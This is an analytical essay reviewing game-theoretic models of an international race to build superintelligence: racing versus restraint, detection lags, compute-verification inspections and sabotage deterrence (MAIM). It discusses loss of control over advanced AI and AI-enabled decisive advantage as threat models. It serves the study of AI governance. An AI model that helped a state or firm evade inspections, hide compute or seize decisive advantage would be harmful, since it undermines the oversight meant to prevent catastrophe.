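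One consequence is a higher risk of war. A government that sees its rival about to gain the power to disarm it has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first, perhaps by cyberattack or with conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leader would be safe from attack only if its rival did not understand what was coming, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. A rival that did not understand would not be racing, and a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips and researchers is unlikely to stay secret. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to build a lead partly so that it can spend some of it on making AI safe.

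The same assumptions make loss of control both worse and more likely. A machine that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous thing anyone could lose control of. One state could outrun all the others only if AI improved extremely quickly, and then control methods that worked on one system might soon fail on a far more capable one.

The few people who controlled a superintelligent AI would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

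Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their table of illustrative payoffs, when read to match their description of the game, gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

Katzke and Futerman make a good case that nobody can consistently believe in the prize and dismiss the danger. This doesn't show that the danger is greater than the prize, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They think any non-negligible risk is enough to make both states prefer mutual restraint. That is true if states want only to survive, since they would gain nothing by dominating a rival that has already stopped. A state that wanted supremacy for its own sake might accept the risk. The case for racing appeals to both gain and fear,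 but Katzke and Futerman leave out the gain by assuming that states want only to survive. Yet they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which seems to go beyond a wish to survive.

The danger of a deliberate attack may also be smaller than they suggest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The paper also describes how a war could start by mistake. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and expect to win.

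Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote that paper with Matthew Rendall, express their own argument as payoffs. (Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so these papers are not independent.) They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They then lower P to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and T to 3 because of their doubts about decisive advantage. They say racing is then no longer dominant.

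This is true only in the strict sense. With T and R both at 3, a state loses nothing by racing against a restrained rival and gains 1 by racing against a racing one, so any doubt about the rival's restraint is a reason to race. Their reasoning supports a stronger result than their numbers do, because a state that races alone also runs many of the risks they describe, but they subtract those risks only when both states race. If the danger lowered T by another point, to 2, the game would be a stag hunt. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to follow.

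### Risking ruin to avoid defeat

A state might accept all of this and still race, because it thinks defeat would be worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. Some people took this view of nuclear war, under the slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

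Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns the argument into a model. Two states are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize, V. Its AI works as intended with probability π. If it fails, both states suffer ruin, at a cost of D each. Deploying costs I. The payoffs are:

- Deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first = −(1 − π)D

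Suppose V = 10, D = 20, I = 1 and π is one half. Deploying first is worth −6 and letting the rival go first is worth −10, so a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. If D rises to 200, the payoffs are −96 and −100, and deploying is still better by 4. The expected harm from ruin is the same whichever state deploys first, so it cancels out. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to start one.

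Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example it runs from V = 2 to V = 22, and raising D to 200 moves the upper limit to 202. The lower limit stays at 2, so states are no keener to deploy, but more of their deployments count as self-destructive. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the argument without algebra. It says that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

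The result depends heavily on the winner taking everything. If second place brought 40% of the prize in the example, a state would gain nothing by going first, so the evidence that leads are short also counts against the suicide region. Tan also treats the rival's acceleration as given. He says the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. His result therefore explains why a state would not stop alone, but does not show that it would race against a rival that had stopped.

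The cancellation also requires the rival's AI to be just as dangerous as one's own. Suppose instead that the rival's AI is sure to work, so losing means subordination but not ruin. If q is the probability that one's own AI causes a catastrophe, and the cost of deploying is negligible, deploying is worth (1 − q)V − qD. Subordination is worth 0, so deploying is better only if q is below V/(V + D). If the rival would also refrain, the alternative to deploying is mutual restraint, which is worth half the prize in the last column of this table.

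| Cost of ruin (D) | Deploying beats safe subordination if q is below | Deploying beats mutual restraint if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Equal to the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 4 times the prize | 20% | 10% |
| 9 times the prize | 10% | 5% |

The top row describes a state that takes "Better dead than Red" literally and considers ruin no worse than subordination. It would accept any risk of ruin short of certainty to avoid defeat, but even this state would prefer mutual restraint if the risk were above 50%. A government that put the risk at 5%, close to the researchers' median for extinction, would still deploy against a restrained rival unless it thought the gap between subordination and ruin was at least nine times the gap between victory and subordination.

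Most governments would probably expect a rival's AI to be neither perfectly safe nor exactly as dangerous as their own. If the cost of ruin, D, is four times the prize, the threshold for deploying instead of accepting defeat is 20% when the rival's AI is perfectly safe and 28% when it has a 10% chance of causing ruin. A government that thinks its own AI is safer than the rival's has an extra incentive to deploy, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D times the difference in safety, so D no longer cancels out, and a higher cost of ruin makes racing more attractive. Warnings about catastrophe could therefore speed up a race if each government thought they applied to the other side's AI.

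## Repeated and continuous-time models: restraint without an enforcer

Governments choose between racing and restraint repeatedly, because they set budgets every year, approve data centres one at a time and can change course when they see what a rival is doing. Each state can therefore threaten to race in future if the other races now, and under some conditions that threat is enough to keep both from racing.

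### Punishing a breach by racing

Suppose two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year, in which a state gets 6 if it races alone, 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means it holds back until the other races and then races forever. A state that races first gets 6 instead of 4 that year, but 2 instead of 4 every later year.

The state benefits from the breach only if it cares little enough about the future. If it values each year's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous year's, the later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is more than the gain of 2 whenever δ is above one half. At δ = 0.9 the state would give up 18 to gain 2, but at δ = 0.3 it would give up less than 1, so it would break the bargain. A leader who expects to lose office soon may be that impatient.

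This example is an instance of a general result called the folk theorem. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved an influential version in 1986. If players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint meets this condition, but so do many unequal bargains, and both sides racing forever is also an equilibrium.

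The game must also have no known last round. If both states know that it will end after ten years, neither has any future cooperation to lose in the tenth year, so both race. Since they will race in the tenth year regardless of what happens in the ninth, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. This happens only in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the only equilibrium of a single round. In a stag hunt, a state would hold back even in the final year if it expected the other to do so.

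### When the next round may never come

Grim trigger works only if there is time to punish a breach, and a state that broke the bargain might get superintelligence first.

Abraham and colleagues include this possibility in a version of their RAND model with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p and arrives with probability 1 − p. Its arrival ends the game, and the states get the payoffs of the one-shot model. In every round without AGI, they earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI:

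- C for each state, if both restrain
- D for each state, if both race
- F for a state that races alone

(C here has nothing to do with the cost of losing control in the moratorium model.) On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before AGI arrives, which is nine rounds when p = 0.9 and one round when p = 0.5. Two states that always restrain can each expect

0.5A + 0.5B + [p/(1 − p)]C,

where A and B are the values of coming first and second.

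If a state breaks a grim-trigger bargain, both race from the next round until AGI arrives. The breach therefore brings the whole shared danger, c, and lowers the later interim returns from C to D. In return, the state gets one round in which it races alone. If AGI arrives in that round, its better odds are worth k, as in the one-shot model. If AGI does not arrive, it earns F instead of D. Its total is

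0.5A + 0.5B − c + [p/(1 − p)]D + (1 − p)k + p(F − D).

Restraint lasts when the first total is larger than the second, which means that

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)k + p(F − D).

The left side is the cost of a breach and the right side is the gain. Here they are for k = 2, c = 1, C = 1, D = 0.8 and F = 1.5:

| Chance of AGI in each round | Cost of a breach | Gain from a breach | Does restraint last? |
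|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (p = 0.9) | 2.80 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 25% (p = 0.75) | 1.60 | 1.03 | Yes |
| 40% (p = 0.6) | 1.30 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 50% (p = 0.5) | 1.20 | 1.35 | No |

With these values of k and c, a one-shot game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the game makes restraint stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 43%.

The threat is powerful because the state that breaks the bargain gets better odds for only one round, while the race it starts lasts until AGI arrives. With no interim returns, the condition reduces to c > (1 − p)k. At p = 0.9 and k = 2, a shared danger above 0.2 would be enough to restrain both states, compared with 2 in the one-shot game.

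That tenfold difference generously assumes that a breach leaves no lasting lead. If the state that broke the bargain kept its better odds for five rounds, c would have to exceed about 0.8, and if it kept them permanently, the threshold would return to 2. The model also holds p fixed, so racing affects who gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives. If racing alone raised the chance of AGI arriving in that round from 10% to 50%, c would have to exceed 1.

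Abraham and colleagues suggest a changing p as a topic for later work. This matters because p would presumably fall as AGI came closer. Suppose both states in the table's example know that p will drop from 0.9 to 0.5 in the eleventh round. They will race from then on, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the tenth round. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the first, just as they would in a game with a known end. Uncertainty about when AGI will come may therefore help states show restraint.

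When p is close to 1, restraint requires little more than that C be greater than D, but it may not be. Two racing states would get better AI products sooner, which would raise D, although they would also spend more and might have more accidents. If D were 1.2 in the example, restraint would fail at p = 0.9.

The threat also has to be credible. Abraham and colleagues assume that a state would always rather race than restrain alone once its rival has started racing. But if a second racing state added a lot of danger, the injured state would harm itself by carrying out its threat, and its rival might not believe the threat. A state also has to notice a breach before it can punish it.

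Without the threat, a long wait for AGI can make restraint harder. Suppose each state commits to one policy until AGI arrives. A state that races alone then gains an extra F − C in every round, so in the example restraint would require c to exceed 6.5 at p = 0.9, but only 2.5 at p = 0.5.

States could also raise C by rewarding each other for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. In the RAND example, raising C from 1 to 1.2 would make restraint stable even at p = 0.5, though the example leaves out what the leader would lose by sharing.

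### A race with no finishing line

Fudenberg returned to the subject with Andrew Koh, an economist at Columbia University, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Their model has two profit-seeking firms whose capabilities build up over time, so a lead lasts until the rival closes it. They say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

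At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm that pauses too late therefore remains in danger until the threshold catches up with its capability.

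A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, means both firms move along the threshold at speed g.

If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both move at the speed of safety, profits grow at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits, and this is the first cutoff. When the hazard is below it, the extra growth is worth the danger. A firm can secure at least the payoff from mutual racing just by racing, whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to accept a bargain that pays less. (Since the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would do the same damage to the value of racing.)

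The second cutoff concerns a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profits by the same amount either way, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

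| Effective hazard | Which of the two patterns is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and restraint |
| Above 1 | Restraint only |

The middle region resembles a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is at the safety threshold and the other is slightly behind. If both race, the leader's payoff is 0.345 (measured against its initial rate of profit). If the leader slows down and its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.340. If the rival draws level and then slows down as well, their equations give the leader about 0.370. Whether the leader gains by slowing down therefore depends on what the rival does after catching up. If the rival never slows, the leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. When two firms start level, a firm that slows down alone doesn't get even that period of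 safety, because the danger depends on the more capable firm, and it still falls behind.

Faster progress on safety favours restraint. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a restrained firm now moves at nine-tenths of full speed and has less to gain by racing. Faster safety progress also makes racing less risky, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first, provided that the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate with distance from the threshold. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance, mutual racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed.

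Stronger rivalry widens the range in which the outcome depends on expectations. If β rises from 1 to 1.8 in the original example, the first cutoff falls to 0.1 and the second stays at 1. When each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's, mutual racing gains them little and a bargain is worth more to both, but neither has any more reason to slow down alone.

Grim trigger works in this model under a milder condition than in RAND's. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, firms that start level at the threshold can sustain permanent restraint if and only if each does at least as well under it as under permanent racing. A firm that speeds up doesn't get a round of racing alone, because its rival sees the change and responds at once. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while.

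The model's most important omission, when applied to states, is a finishing line. A firm that falls behind earns less but can always keep going and respond, while a state whose rival had superintelligence might not be able to. The firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is, but nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be before people lost control of it. The model may be too pessimistic about states in one respect, because the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the players cared about the harm to everyone else, as a government presumably would.

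Restraint also has to begin early enough. If AI is already far above the safety threshold, firms that pause must wait a long time, losing growth and remaining in danger while they do. They therefore keep racing, even when they could have shown restraint if they had started from a safer point.

### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that can stop developing AI only once, and permanently. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." In the model, developing more capable AI is dangerous but using existing AI is safe, so once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they continue to profit.

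Backward induction limits the race here, although the same reasoning destroys restraint in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Beyond a certain level of capability, the hazard is so high that a firm would stop immediately if its rival had stopped. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at that level, its rival will see this and stop too. Since neither has to fear that the other will carry on alone, neither goes any further.

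The limit may be far beyond what is safe. With one set of the paper's illustrative figures, a firm whose rival had never started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, and the chance of a disaster by then works out at 44%. Two competing firms could go on to about 3.5, where the chance is 78%.

The argument also requires each firm to be sure that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, and they also let news of a stop arrive late. They consider a case in which each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. So a government might have to convince its rival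 that it is willing to stop, as well as that stopping is in both their interests.

### Laggards who gamble

A state that is behind may see little point in a bargain that preserves its rival's lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that gradually master a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology to gain a decisive advantage. If it tries, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can win without any risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is again enmity but is always less than 1 here.

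A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. The laggard is sure to lose if it waits, while an attempt now has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing. Waiting is worth −e and the attempt is worth −0.1 − 0.7e, so the laggard should gamble if e is more than one-third. If poorer technology reduces its chance of winning to 5% and the risk of disaster stays at 10%, e has to be more than two-thirds.

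Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. A laggard waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor. In that case, the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning, the laggard cuts corners on safety. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the former laggard can get the same performance from a system it understands better. The leader may take more risks when it faces a reckless laggard, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

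When there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues pick the least dangerous one, so the gambling does not come from assuming the worst about the players. But they restrict states to strategies that depend only on who currently knows what, so no state can reward or punish another for its past conduct. This rules out grim trigger. A bargain with side payments might therefore hold back a laggard that would gamble in their model.

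They consider whether other countries should help a laggard catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They are wary of both and think it may be better to reduce enmity, since in their model lower enmity never increases the danger.

Their findings on safety research seem to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is slightly ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has a chance of disaster above about 20%, both states can hold back from using it. If the chance is below about 17%, they use it at every stage. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. The two papers define progress on safety differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the level of capability that firms can reach without any risk, so a restrained firm gives up less. In the other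 model, it makes a reckless act less deadly but still dangerous, which makes the act more tempting.

### Risks that accumulate

Repeated play does not always encourage restraint. In his RAND paper, Root models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each sabotages the other. The competition gets worse when he adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that come with breakthroughs in AGI, or the possibility of a preemptive strike.

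The folk theorem allows for endless conflict as well as restraint. Repetition generally helps restraint most when every round starts afresh. If a lead from one round carries over into the next, a state that restrains itself early faces worse odds in every later round, and the first rounds become the most important to win.

Root thinks the cumulative risks of racing could make cooperation possible. Those risks matter most to a government that looks many rounds ahead. Suppose each round of racing carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. A government that considers one round at a time might accept that for a modest gain, but one that expects its own breach to start a 30-round race has to weigh a risk of about 45%. A government that thinks the race will happen whatever it does will ignore most of that risk, because holding back would not remove it.

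## Detecting and punishing a state that breaks an agreement

The threat of a race can keep two states to an agreement only if each would learn of the other's breach in time to respond. In the simplest repeated games, players see every move at the end of the round. Governments may take much longer to discover a breach, as they did when the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them.

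### How late is too late

Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag to their model of two competing firms. AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it, so a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag of L, when the rival deploys what it has built. The firms start level, with their deployed models at the safety threshold. Each keeps to the speed of safety, g, until it sees the other go faster, and then races permanently. A firm that cheats can run at full speed for L units of time while its rival holds back. That gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps after the rival starts racing too.

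This example uses the earlier figures (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5), a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever either firm is above the threshold. As a multiple of a firm's initial rate of profit, permanent restraint is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, permanent mutual racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, and cheating that the rival never discovers is worth 1/2.4, or 0.417. Each denominator is the discount rate, minus the growth rate of profits, plus the hazard. If the rival discovers the cheating after a lag of L, cheating is worth 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L). This value rises with L and reaches 0.400 when L is about 0.61, which Fudenberg and Koh call L*. With a longer lag, cheating is worth more than restraint, so restraint breaks down.

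The model's unit of time has no fixed length. In one unit, the profits of two racing firms grow about 2.7-fold. If that growth took a year, L* would be a little over seven months.

The limit changes a great deal with the hazard, even when the other figures stay the same:

| Hazard | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Cheating never discovered | Longest lag at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
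| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | None: restraint always fails |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.323 | 0.385 | No limit |

When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms would rather race together than hold back together, so the threat of a race doesn't deter cheating, even if cheating is detected immediately. When the hazard is above 1, a firm that cheats does worse than if it had held back, even if it is never caught, because it is exposed to the danger it creates. Detection matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, and it has to be faster when racing is less dangerous.

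Quick detection also cannot stop a race that has already begun. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium at every detection lag and every level of hazard, because if one firm slows down alone, its rival's racing still determines how great the danger is.

States probably have less time than these firms, because a rival's secret project might finish before anyone detected it. If such a project had a 5% chance of reaching superintelligence each month, it would have a 14% chance of doing so if detection took three months, and a 46% chance if it took a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal work, and the equivalent for states would be resident inspectors.

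But faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot restart once they stop, and whose rivals learn of the stop after a random delay. If the delays are long, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to hear of it and follow in time, so both may race until disaster. If the delays are short, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. When each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster news can at first make things worse, because the wait for proof becomes short enough to tempt firms that would otherwise have stopped at once. Even faster news makes immediate stopping stable again. A half-built inspection system could therefore make two wary governments more inclined to wait for each other.

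### Knowing that a rival complies, and knowing how close it is

Openness could increase the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but it makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's lag model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also studies how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

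These results are compatible because the players learn different things. In Armstrong's race, a team learns how close its rival is, and so how much it might gain by taking fewer safety precautions. In the lag model, a firm learns whether its rival is still keeping to the agreed speed, and so whether it can do the same without falling behind.

A treaty could try to provide the second kind of knowledge without much of the first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three goals for verification: locating the computers used for AI, checking that known computers are not doing a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are authentic. An inspector could report that a data centre had not done a large training run, without revealing how capable its owner's AI was. Evaluation results, however, do show how capable a rival's models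 are.

Even so, a state that counts its rival's chips learns something about how fast the rival could go if the deal collapsed. But knowing that the race is close is most dangerous when a state thinks it could race ahead undetected. Good compliance checks make that harder, so they should also limit the harm from what inspectors learn about a rival's position.

### What inspectors could check

Ideally a treaty would restrict dangerous AI and leave the rest alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the science of AI safety is too immature for this, and uses a limit on training computation instead. Computation has the advantage of needing physical equipment. Very few companies design advanced AI chips, and very few factories make them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as power plants produce, so they are hard to hide.

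Inspectors could start with methods from nuclear arms control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the precedent of a treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured visits, in which inspectors counted warheads on missiles and weapons on bombers. Inspectors at a data centre could check the chips, which might carry unique identifiers, confirm that their total computing power was below the limit, and read the records of large training runs. Other inspectors could visit the chip factories.

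*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspection as deployable now. It cites one study that found no technological obstacle to periodic visits to data centres. According to another, some further research is necessary but no breakthrough. The main drawback is that visits are labour-intensive and do not provide continuous monitoring, so the interval between them adds to the detection lag. If inspectors come once a year on a known date, a state can start cheating the day after they leave and have almost a year before the next visit. With the earlier illustrative figures, in which states keep to the agreement if the lag is no more than about seven months, yearly visits would be too rare but quarterly ones would be enough. Surprise visits would work better still, since a state could not plan around them.

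Finding out what the chips are doing between visits is harder. The most demanding level of assurance in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* combines short-notice inspections, tests that destroy samples of hardware, and continuous monitoring for active deception. The researchers who proposed this level call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers secure enclosures for AI hardware and ways for two sides to verify the hardware and code together. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for states that do not trust each other, is still a draft, and its author asks engineers and diplomats to point out errors.

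Inspectors also need to know where to go. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images with suppliers' records and visits to suspicious sites. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. Inspectors using these methods would struggle to find a well-guarded underwater site or a project spread over many small sites. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners might still expose a dispersed project, because neither depends on anyone spotting a large building.

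### Hidden chips and better algorithms

How much a few hidden chips matter depends on what everyone else is doing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China follow a course called Plan A and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the two states would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them all to data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

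The project's forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% of its stock, a training run that would take the whole stock a month would take the hidden chips more than five years. The forecasters think a secret project of that size would need over a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they halved the computation needed for a given result every year, after about six years the hidden chips could do as much in a month as the whole stock once could. Plan A therefore includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and it treats the deal as a way to use a decade or two well rather than as a permanent settlement. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its writers had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about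 them.

In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to stop them publishing such discoveries, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Counting large data centres would not help then, and the deal would survive only if both governments were frightened enough to hold back unobserved. This is the high-hazard case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint does not depend on detection.

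Plan A also defends against hidden chips by letting permitted AI keep improving. Both states raise a common ceiling on capability at the same pace, so a secret project has to overtake AI that is still improving before it gives its owner any advantage. Under a complete halt, the same hidden chips could eventually put a cheating state ahead of everyone. A ban is easier to check than a slow race in some ways, since any large training run would be a breach, but it also makes a small undetected breach more valuable.

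Even with perfect inspection, the states would have to bargain over who ends up ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to accept. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. This problem does not arise in most of the two-state models, because their players are identical and value mutual restraint equally. When one state is ahead, the value of restraint to each depends on the terms, and there may be no terms that both prefer to a race.

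### The threat of sabotage

A state that answers a breach by racing may be too late, and it adds to the danger it was trying to avoid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, discuss sabotaging the rival's project instead. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear deterrent threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM would act before its rival's AI became unstoppable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore reject criticisms that MAIM lacks features of nuclear deterrence such as an arsenal that can survive a first strike. They see MAIM as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can build a more stable system with inspections. The threat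 would also give states a reason to accept inspectors, since a government that can prove its compliance is less likely to be attacked.

Whether the threat deters a state depends on what the state loses if sabotage succeeds. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a state gains 10 if its secret project succeeds and loses 5 if a rival disrupts it. The state should hold back if it thinks the chance of disruption is above two-thirds. If it would lose only 1, the chance has to be above 91%.

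Some critics think a state would indeed lose little by going ahead with its project. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival wrecked it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to go ahead would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate, after which other states could escalate. These are good reasons to expect the threat to slow a race. Making restraint stable is harder, because the state has to believe that its rivals would escalate despite some risk to themselves.

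### When compliance brings no safety

Deterrence also fails if a state expects sabotage whether or not it keeps the agreement, as in the first of Root's games.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1 but adds 2 by improving its relative position, and lowers the victim's payoff by 3. If neither state sabotages, both get 0. A state that sabotages alone gets 1 and its victim gets −3, and if both do it, each gets −2. Sabotage is the dominant strategy, even against a rival that has broken no promise. Holding back its AI would not protect a state from sabotage, so it might decide to race after all.

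MAIM needs more selective sabotage, in which states attack only projects that cross a line. Suppose a state that sabotaged a rival that had not crossed the line lost a further 2 in sanctions or broken alliances. Sabotaging alone would then be worth −1 instead of 1, and the game would become a stag hunt, in which neither state has reason to attack first.

Such a penalty requires other states to know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the fear of losing a project can deter a state even if nobody could prove who had sabotaged it. That is true of a state considering breaking the agreement, but one considering keeping it also wants to know that others would be punished for attacking it, and they can't be if nobody can trace the attack.

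### Red lines, hardened projects and escalation

Critics of MAIM complain that nobody has said what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research conducted entirely by AI systems. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years, and that states could use inspections to set earlier lines with more margin. This dispute is again about the detection lag, and nobody can settle it until somebody attempts a recursion.

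Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness about where the line is. American generals have hinted that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But a blackout is obvious to everyone, while a data centre that has started a recursion may look no different from outside. Vague lines are more dangerous when the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has crossed them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to narrow the disagreement. If talks don't, they say, a limited early act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. This would work only if the rival recognised the sabotage and knew who was responsible.

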